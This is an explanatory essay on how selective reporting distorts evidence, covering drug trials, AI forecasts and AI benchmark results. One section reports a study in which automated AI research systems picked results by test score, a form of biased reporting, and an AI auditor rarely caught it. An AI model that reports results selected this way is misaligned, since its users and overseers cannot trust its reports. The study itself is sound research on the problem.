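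Researchers can do all of this in good faith. Simmons and colleagues looked through roughly 30 articles and found that researchers had discarded reaction times as "too slow" at cut-offs ranging from one second to five. Each cut-off is defensible, so a researcher hoping for a particular result can easily come to believe that the cut-off that produces it is the right one. The simulations show how much harm this freedom can do, but not how often researchers use it.

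### The antidepressant trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes drug companies register every trial they intend to use in an application for approval, say in advance how they will analyse it, and submit the results, whatever they are. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared these submissions with what medical journals published on 12 antidepressants, which companies had tested in 74 trials on 12,564 patients.

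The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Turner and colleagues could find no journal article for 22 of these, and in their opinion another 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. Only three were published as negative or questionable. A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have thought that 94% of trials succeeded, when the FDA's figure for all the trials was 51%.

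The drugs' apparent benefit grew by less. Turner and colleagues measured it in standard deviations so that they could compare trials with different rating scales. The average benefit over placebo was 0.31 in the full file and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. Using the FDA's figures for the published trials alone, they got 0.37. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore added about 0.06, and differences between the FDA's and the journals' figures for the same trials added about 0.04. In the 11 trials that changed from not positive to positive, the planned main outcome was not significant. Nine of the articles omitted it and two put it below a better result.

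The drugs beat placebo on average even when unpublished trials were included. A reader who averaged the published effects would have been much less wrong than one who counted successful trials.

de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, followed a larger set of 105 trials, including the original 74, through more stages. The FDA had judged 52 of them negative or questionable. Of these, 25 reached publication, and omitted or switched outcomes made ten of the 25 look positive. That left 15, but most of their authors softened the bad news (five abstracts concluded that the drug worked anyway), and only four articles said unambiguously that the drug had not done better than placebo. Other researchers then cited the positive trials about three times as often as the negative ones.

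In an update with the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) found that journals inflated the benefit of four newer antidepressants by only 0.05. It is unclear whether stricter registration rules explain the smaller inflation. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a 2010 review, found examples of the bias for 40 medical conditions. But the reviewers were looking for examples, so their list can't show how common the bias is.

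Turner and colleagues could not tell whether authors had not submitted their disappointing trials or editors had rejected them. A 2014 study of social-science experiments by Franco and colleagues, summarised in Chauhan's *Dead Science Walking* (2026), suggests that authors do much of the selecting. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published and 60 points more likely to be written up.

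### Detecting and correcting the bias

Most fields have no equivalent of the FDA's file, so statisticians try to infer the missing studies from the published ones. A funnel plot shows each study as a dot, with its estimated effect on one axis and its standard error on the other. The standard error is roughly how far chance would typically move the estimate, and it is larger for small studies. Small studies should therefore scatter widely around the average and large ones should cluster near it, forming a funnel. If researchers have not published their small, disappointing studies, one side of the funnel's wide end will have fewer dots than the other. The method assumes that nothing else links a study's size to its result, but small trials might, for instance, recruit sicker patients who respond better to treatment.

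In *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, Trinquart, Chatellier and Ravaud (2012) tested these tools on the published antidepressant trials and checked the results against the FDA's records. The funnel plots showed no clear sign of bias for any of the 12 drugs, although 23 of the 74 trials were missing. One likely reason is that each drug had only about four published trials. Another is that the unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, so the plots weren't missing small trials in particular.

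Trinquart and colleagues then tried two corrections. A regression used the relation between effect and standard error to estimate what an infinitely large trial would find. A selection model estimated how likely each kind of trial was to be published and gave more weight to the kinds that were probably missing. Averaged over the 12 drugs, the benefit was 0.42 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's file. The selection model gave 0.34, close to the FDA figure, but the regression gave 0.16 and removed almost all of the effect for fluoxetine (Prozac). The selection model benefited from its users' assumption that less precise trials were less likely to be published, and from their starting guesses for the probabilities. Both methods also assumed that the bias worked similarly for every drug. Without the FDA's file, it would have been hard to know which correction to believe.

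P-curve, a later method from the three psychologists behind the Beatles experiment, uses only significant results. If there is no real effect and no p-hacking, significant p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so a fifth fall below 0.01 and another fifth between 0.04 and 0.05. If there is a real effect, and each study has an 80% chance of detecting it, about 74% fall below 0.01 and only 3% between 0.04 and 0.05. A cluster just under 0.05 suggests p-hacking. The method assumes that significance decides which results get published, and it needs a set of independent studies that report precise p-values for their main tests.

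AI research seldom provides what these methods need. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 2,289 studies of routing, the choice of which model, or which part of an AI system, handles a given input. The studies used 228 named benchmarks and 81 metrics, so Mai and colleagues could not pool the effects or draw a funnel plot. Only a quarter of the studies with an empirical comparison reported repeated runs or any other measure of random variation.

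A cruder check compared papers that named a journal or conference with preprints, which authors post without waiting for reviewers. Of the papers with a named venue, 78.8% reported that their method improved quality, compared with 73.5% of preprints. There was no such gap for savings in computation. This fits a preference among reviewers for quality gains, but it would also appear if reviewers simply accepted better methods more often.

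### Selection in AI research itself

Selection is unusually easy to observe in automated research systems, which plan experiments, run them and write the paper, because an investigator can give them the same choice hundreds of times. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two of these systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. Machine-learning researchers normally use training and validation data to choose between versions of a method, and keep a separate test set for one final measurement. If they compare many versions on the test set and report the best one, part of its lead is due to luck, much as in p-hacking.

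Luo and colleagues gave Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 five candidate results to choose from. At first, the candidate with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score. The researchers then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else. Agent Laboratory chose the best-trained candidate in 78.5% of 200 trials before the reversal and 43.5% after it, while The AI Scientist v2 went from 82% to 31.5%. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst-trained candidate before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. A careful human might also hesitate over a candidate with a terrible test score, so not every switch was unreasonable. But once a test score has been used to choose a candidate, it is no longer a fair measure of how good that candidate is.

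The same systems did not seem to choose flattering metrics. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mostly on which metric the instructions mentioned first. Luo and colleagues also tested whether an AI auditor could detect selection by test score. It was right 53.5% of the time, barely better than chance, when it saw only the finished paper, and 70% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026), in *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, found no sign that human-written papers gave computing costs more often when AI had performed better, although one would expect researchers to leave out unflattering costs. They collected 2,507 comparisons between methods from 268 scientific papers, and fewer than half of the comparisons included numerical costs. Their test for selective reporting covered the 1,122 comparisons where AI replaced an older method (p = 0.81).

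The test looked at performance, so it leaves open whether authors omit costs because they are high. The paper's tables contain a hint that they might. AI usually costs less than the simulations it replaces and more than traditional statistics, and numerical costs were available for 46% of the comparisons with simulations but only 36% of those with statistics. This difference may have an innocent explanation, because speed is often the whole reason for replacing a simulation. Many of the comparisons also come from the same papers, so the difference is weaker evidence than the counts suggest.

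Chauhan estimates that automated research systems could amplify the publication bias in the literature they learn from by a factor of 2.18. That figure is the product of three multipliers (1.4, 1.3 and 1.2), which Chauhan chose with other research in mind but did not measure in any such system.

### What carries over to AI risk communication

The same arithmetic of repeated attempts applies to AI evaluations. A developer who can vary the prompt, the number of attempts and the scoring rule has the same kind of freedom as the researcher in the simulations, and so does a campaigner who wants a frightening result. Either can also switch outcomes by running a test as planned and then putting a different score in the headline.

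The measured sizes of these biases don't carry over to AI. The inflation of one third comes from trials of one class of drugs, whose makers all wanted the same result, whereas in AI the desired result varies. When a developer would rather find no dangerous ability, significance testing makes that result easy to get. If a model improves people's performance by half a standard deviation, a trial with 20 people in each group will detect the improvement only about a third of the time. The rest of the time, the developer can truthfully report no significant effect.

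Funnel plots and p-curves are little use on a system card or a campaign leaflet, because one model's results on a dozen different tests aren't a set of comparable studies, and a transcript has no p-value. Companies and campaigns also publish without a journal, but this difference matters less if researchers abandon many null results before any editor sees them. The lack of a complete record of results matters more. Turner and colleagues could count the 23 missing trials because companies had been required to tell the FDA about them. Nobody expects a campaign to list the transcripts it didn't use, and a developer that publishes a summary of its tests can usually choose which ones to mention, so outsiders can't calculate AI figures equivalent to Turner's 94% and 51%.

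## Choosing which forecasts to cite

Outsiders can check forecasts more easily than a company's tests, because the organisers of large surveys usually publish their questions and the spread of the answers. But this also lets speakers pick the answers that suit them, since the same survey often contains both early and late dates, or both high and low probabilities.

The newest expert-panel dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave a date of 2050 and the median superforecaster gave 2047.

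"Experts expect AGI by 2050" would still be a poor summary. The experts gave that date on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought only 80% likely. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance implied by a median date gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the two medians may come from different people. The definition is also demanding, as the system must beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Strictly, the experts were predicting when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

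*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This is a policy preference, but a campaigner could cite it alongside the panel's dates as though both were predictions.

Anyone who cites a forecast is choosing who answered, the exact question, the answer scale, the statistic and the date.

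### Who answered

In 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 22 people spend eight weeks discussing whether, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover. At the end, the median forecast was 20% among the 11 "concerned" participants and 0.12% among the 11 sceptics. A speaker could present either figure as the view of people who had studied the question at length.

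Neither figure describes experts in general, because the organisers recruited people who disagreed. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and the effective altruism community recommended the experts in the concerned group. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Averaging the two groups wouldn't fix this, because the organisers decided how many of each to invite.

People also choose which events to attend, so an audience's forecasts may not match those of other groups. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was between 40% and 60%. AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023 had a median of 5%. Kestin and Soares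 say the gap probably reflects who chose to attend, among other things. They had also asked their audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The organisers invited about 20,000, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, so about one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, declined because he thought many of the questions took the viewpoint of people who already fear AI. The journal version of the paper reports similar response rates across most of the groups compared. That is reassuring, but people who shared Dietterich's objection may still have declined to take part.

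Some speakers handpick their experts. *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), an article from the news outlet Zeteo, presents nine experts who warn that AI could soon wipe out humanity, but another outlet could have found nine who disagree.

### The exact question

Grace and colleagues asked researchers about full automation in two ways. Researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but put the 50% date for all occupations being fully automatable at 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet the dates are 69 years apart. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* used the earlier date. A sceptic could have cited the later one just as accurately, but the gap suggests that many researchers had no settled date in mind.

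Questions about "AI disasters" also cover very different events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a much lower chance that by 2050 AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

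Even the size of the disagreement between Rosenberg's two groups depends on the question. When the question covered the next thousand years and included large falls in population or wellbeing, the concerned participants gave a probability of 40% and the sceptics 30%. A writer can therefore quote the forecasts for 2100 to show that experts are deeply divided, or those for the next thousand years to show that they broadly agree.

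Leaving out a few words can also change a forecast's meaning. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives a median of 60% for AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a million-dollar reward. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), mentions AI solving one but omits the possibility of it substantially helping. The review does usefully report the spread, with a quarter of experts at 81% or higher and another quarter at 30% or lower.

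Companies can choose questions that suit their marketing. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that 97.6% of 250 respondents expected AI to bring an important discovery in their field sooner. The respondents had imagined a discovery that would take ten years without AI. *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that their answers don't show whether AI has accelerated research.

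### The answer scale and the statistic

The largest effect of wording came from a Forecasting Research Institute survey of the public, in which asking about extinction in odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates by a factor of about a million. In the comments under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader suggests that a percentage scale draws people towards numbers between 1 and 99. Another replies that people who answered in odds had also seen many examples of very unlikely events, which may have mattered more than the format. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, but either way, a public estimate of extinction risk needs to be reported with the answer format used.

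Kestin and Soares gave their audience seven ranges to choose from, and only one was below 5%. The researchers in 2023 could enter any number, and their median of 5% would have fallen on the edge of that lowest range.

On the same question, the researchers' mean was 16.2%, more than three times their median. A few high answers can produce such a gap. If ten people answer 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%, their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, although only three of them answered above the mean. "The typical researcher says 5%" and "researchers on average say 16%" are both true, but a reader who hears only one of them can't tell how widely the answers were spread.

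The most common answer in a survey can differ from the median. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that Americans most often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 1%, but their median answer was about 15%.

### When the forecasters answered

Forecasts about AI also go out of date quickly. In Grace's surveys, the date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The median forecast in a 2022 survey of 33 superforecasters was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, according to the 80,000 Hours summary in *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The 2026 panel's figures imply a chance of about 40% by 2047, though under a different definition.

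*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks individual forecasters' predicted dates for AGI. All but one of the forecasters who revised their dates during 2025 moved them later, while everyone who revised them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. A speaker could cite the 2025 revisions to argue that forecasters are backing away from their predictions, or the 2026 revisions to argue that they are growing more alarmed.

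### A scenario's year and its authors' medians

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which AI becomes superhuman during 2027. Many readers would take the year in the title for the central estimate. A note added that November explained that 2027 had been the authors' modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later.

A forecast's most likely year and its median year can differ a great deal when the probability has a long tail. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 4% chance of arriving before 2027, 16% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total passes 50%. The forecast gives an 80% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of 2027, so it doesn't justify promising AGI by then, and the absence of AGI on 1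 January 2028 wouldn't refute it.

The authors' later revisions concern several different milestones.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | AI that a leading company would keep over all its human programmers | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | AI that a company would prefer to the best human research team | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
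| November 2026 | The same | Likely during 2027 (all the authors) |
| November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives the forecasts for programming, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the rest. A speaker who said that the forecast had moved "from 2029 to 2027" would be comparing different milestones.

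A single assumption can also move these dates a long way. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's forecasting model originally relied on METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that people strongly disagree about whether the trend in time horizons will speed up, and that this can lead to vastly different predictions.

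A speaker can get an early or late date from the same data by choosing an assumption that the data don't yet settle, such as how doubling times will change. Suppose that the time horizon was three hours in May 2026, that the next doubling takes four months, and that full automation of programming requires a horizon of a hundred working years, which is 16 doublings away. If every doubling takes four months, AI reaches that horizon in late 2031. If each doubling takes 18% less time than the one before, AI reaches it in early 2028, and if each takes 18% longer, in late 2050. With a target of one working year instead, the dates range only from late 2027 to 2033.

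### Choosing forecasters by their track record

Citing only people whose past predictions came true can make almost any view look authoritative. If 421 people answered five yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about 13 would get all five right. A speaker could then cite any of the 13 as a forecaster with a perfect record.

Citing only failed predictions is just as easy. The website AI Forecast Ledger collects what it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI". According to its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), one of the five forecasts settled by September 2026 had come true. The failures included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

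*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts from superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and Todd himself with the previous 18 months of progress, and reached the opposite conclusion. In December 2024, for instance, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

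Both accounts can be right. Highly publicized predictions tend to be bold, and bold predictions often give dates that are too early, so the Ledger's 20% is weak evidence about forecasters in general. The result also depends on the scoring rules. Todd says that what company leaders promised within six months generally took six to 18 months, and thinks this makes them only a little too optimistic, but a yes-or-no scorecard would count a prediction that came true a year late as a miss.

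The annual State of AI Report includes grades for its own past predictions. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, notes that of the previous year's ten predictions, two came true, five partly did and three failed. A writer could cite this as a success rate of 20% or 70%, depending on whether partial successes count. The new edition's last prediction is "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI, which gives the authors a lot of discretion in grading it.

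Scoring every question in a set fixed in advance removes much of the freedom to choose which forecasts to cite. The research organisation Epoch AI did this for a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
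| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were too low on five of the seven questions and too high on two, though two of the five low forecasts were very close. Citing only the revenue figure would suggest that the forecasters had badly underestimated AI, while the software score alone would suggest that they had overestimated it. Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise each of its own ratings for four risks. OpenAI raised three of the ratings, to which forecasters had given chances of 65%, 60% and 30%, and dropped the fourth category.

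A fixed set of questions still reflects the choices of whoever wrote it. About half of this survey concerned benchmarks related to AI research, and most participants came through the organisers' newsletter and social media posts. Half of the participants expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030. They did about as well as the rest, so the results don't support one group over the other.

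Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, scored their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. When they averaged over individual predictions instead of categories, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They explained why they preferred the 65% figure, which later data raised to about 75%.

### The spread of views in late 2026

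In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and many forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though earlier in the year he would have said it was at least the better part of a decade away. The researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. A month before METR's estimate, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) had already given "about a 50% chance we all die" because of AI smarter than humans.

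In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) replies that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research. People who expect slow progress often argue that an excellent AI researcher would still lack data from other fields, and a faster pace at one AI company doesn't show that they are wrong.

An obvious choice for a speaker who wants a calm expert is Ege Erdil, a researcher who has publicly argued that human-level AI is still decades away. But as Epoch AI points out, someone may forecast a late date because they think benchmarks reveal little about progress towards human-level AI, rather than because they expect slow gains on benchmarks, and this is a crucial difference between Erdil and Lifland. A speaker who quotes only their dates leaves out this disagreement.

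### Two slanted paragraphs and a fair one

The three paragraphs below use the same sources, which are the expert panel's 2026 surveys, the 2023 survey of researchers and Epoch AI's review. The panel's expectations about health come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. An alarming version might read:

> Experts think a major AI disaster is more likely than not by 2050. If AI advances rapidly this decade, they see a 10% chance that it will cause a catastrophe this century that kills more than a tenth of humanity. AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or something similarly permanent at 16% on average, and give even odds that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047. Progress also keeps surprising forecasters. They expected leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in revenue by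 the end of 2025, but the companies reached $30 billion.

A reassuring version might read:

> Experts expect rapid AI progress to cut yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria from about 2.5 million in 2023 to 500,000 by 2050, and to raise American life expectancy to 95 by 2100. If progress is slow, they put the chance of a global AI catastrophe this century at only 2%. The typical AI researcher puts the risk of extinction or something similarly permanent at 5%, and researchers don't see a 50% chance of all jobs being automated until 2116. Forecasters have also overestimated AI before. They expected it to score 88% on a leading programming test by the end of 2025, but it scored 81%.

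Both paragraphs are accurate. The alarming one uses the mean, the rapid scenario and the earlier date, and doesn't mention that a "major disaster" can mean 50 deaths. The reassuring one takes its benefits from the rapid scenario and its risk from the slow one, so it describes a future that no expert forecast. A fairer version might read:

In mid-2026, the median expert on a panel saw a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity if AI progress by 2030 is rapid, and a 2% chance if it is slow. The median forecast for American life expectancy was 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. The experts gave a 62% chance of a much smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median chance of 5% and a mean of 16% for human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Their forecast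 date for full automation was 2047 or 2116, depending on the wording of the question. On seven numerical questions about 2025, the median forecast was too low five times and too high twice. The forecast for AI revenue was too low by almost half, and the forecast for public concern was about three times too high.

The fair paragraph is harder to quote and has no obvious headline. It also omits some results, such as the experts' view that even rapid progress would barely change people's satisfaction with their lives. But it presents the risks and benefits of each scenario together, and a reader who later saw the omitted results would have less reason to feel misled.

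## Choosing which benchmark results to show

Benchmark scores depend less on opinion than forecasts do, since anyone using the same tasks and scoring rule should get roughly the same number. But chance affects every score, so a company that takes many measurements and publishes the best one tends to report a score inflated by luck.

Suppose a company builds 27 versions of a chatbot, each of which would score 1,200 on a perfectly accurate test. The real test has a standard error of 11 points. If the company announces only the highest of the 27 scores, that score will be genuine, but on average it will be about 1,222, two standard errors too high. Most of the overestimate comes from the first few versions. The expected overestimate is 0.56 standard errors for the best of two, 1.5 for the best of ten, 2.0 for the best of 27 and 2.5 for the best of 100.

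Real versions differ in quality, so the winning score partly reflects a better version. If the versions' true scores also have a standard deviation of 11 points, the best of 27 will measure about 31 points above the average version, and about half of that lead is real. Picking a version this way is therefore sensible, but advertising the winning score is misleading, because the same version would probably score about 16 points lower on a fresh test.

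### Twenty-seven versions on Chatbot Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 unreleased models that Meta was testing on Chatbot Arena in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Chatbot Arena was then the best-known ranking of chatbots. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rate players who have not all met each other. A chatbot with a lead of d points should win this share of its contests against the other:

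1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 22 points is worth about 53% of the votes, and a lead of 100 points about 64%.

Singh and colleagues combined records of about two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find the private tests, they used about 5,800 contests they had collected from the site in early 2025. Google had ten private variants in that period. Meta had 43 in total, including 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. A company could test many variants and publish only the score of the one it preferred. The researchers had a stake in the matter because several worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They began looking into it after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few contests.

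*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates the advantage of testing multiple variants because the scores of the variants that Meta dropped were unavailable. It gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but elsewhere a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. The first figure requires scores to vary with a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, also objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the variance was arbitrary. It put the real boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to nothing as new votes came in.

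A rough calculation supports LMArena's claim about how much luck can raise a score. If a chatbot wins about half of its 3,000 contests, its score has a standard error of about six points, so the luckiest of 50 identical chatbots would score about 14 points too high. A company can gain more if its variants differ in quality, but LMArena argues that this is a benefit because the leaderboard has helped the company find its best model.

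Singh and colleagues also tried this themselves by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, since the copies were identical, but a company that can choose which of two scores to publish benefits from the noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so some of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

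Private testing also gives companies prompts they can train on. When Singh and colleagues ran three variants instead of one, they collected 19.4% of the Arena's prompts rather than 5.9%. In another experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little to improve its performance on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show a gain on the Arena itself.

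The two sides also disagreed about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and suspected that only some providers knew private testing was possible. LMArena said that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any provider could test as many variants as the platform could handle, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models in early 2025.

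In its reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly that everyone may test several variants, to mark retired models, and to label some scores "provisional". The label would apply when a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, and would stay until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. If the score still averages old votes with new ones, about half of the boost from luck could remain by then. LMArena did not promise to publish the scores of dropped variants, which was the paper's first recommendation, or to cap the number of private tests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* later appeared at the NeurIPS conference, with an abstract that attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" instead of naming Meta.

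### One model, two scores

The test setup can change a score far more than luck does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which models play simple puzzle games without instructions. The software around the model, called a harness, passes it the game and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, uses a standard harness that gives every model the same minimal interface.

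In July 2026, OpenAI objected to the standard harness for the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. OpenAI's products keep the reasoning and summarise long histories. With those two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

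When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize ran it both ways and published both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The table also includes earlier scores, including one from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and later ones from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. All the scores are for games that ARC Prize does not fully publish.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
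|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

In November 2026, a writer could truthfully report either that GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score or that it had missed almost a third of the marks. Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead of Astra on the standard setup, but someone who compares Fable's 81.2% with Astra's 100% will think Astra is far ahead.

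In September, many people made a similar comparison between Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score of 99.9% on the adapted setup and Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) traces how the two scores spread together, including in launch coverage by Constantin's own outlet. Comparing them makes the improvement look like 92 points, when it was 55 on the standard setup. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", without mentioning the setup in that sentence.

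There is a good case for each setup. The standard one holds conditions constant, but it may handicap models trained to rely on their earlier reasoning. The adapted one is closer to what customers use, but its score partly reflects the surrounding software. Constantin reports that Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than its best standard score. By comparison, reasoning effort hardly mattered within the adapted setup. Astra's best result, which OpenAI quoted, was 99.9%, and it scored 98.6% at maximum effort.

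The problem predates ARC-AGI-3. Reiter (2025) describes an outsider, Alejandro Cuadron, who tested OpenAI's o1 on a set of software repairs and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter thinks OpenAI's changes to the test might be justified but made comparisons with other systems meaningless.

### Benchmarks, rivals, attempts and axes

Even when everyone uses the same setup, a company can choose which subject's results to show. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee, Epoch AI) breaks down an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 points to 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. It set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable by 164 to 167 in software engineering. OpenAI could emphasize mathematics and Anthropic software engineering, and each would appear to have the better model. *Evaluation Cards* found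 that the published record is patchy, so readers may not notice which subject is missing.

A company can also choose which rivals to show. Some of the charts that OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 showed only OpenAI's own models (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). A new model will usually beat its predecessor, so such a chart does little to help customers decide whether to switch from a competitor.

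Most of the other charts showed cost as well as score. The best scores of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were often similar, but OpenAI's models reached any given score at a much lower cost. Plotting cost is reasonable because customers pay it, but it is also where OpenAI looked strongest. Mowshowitz calls the charts "somewhat selected" and singles out the first, which included Fable 5.2 at its most expensive setting. Leaving cost out wouldn't be neutral either, because a chart of scores alone would have hidden OpenAI's price advantage.

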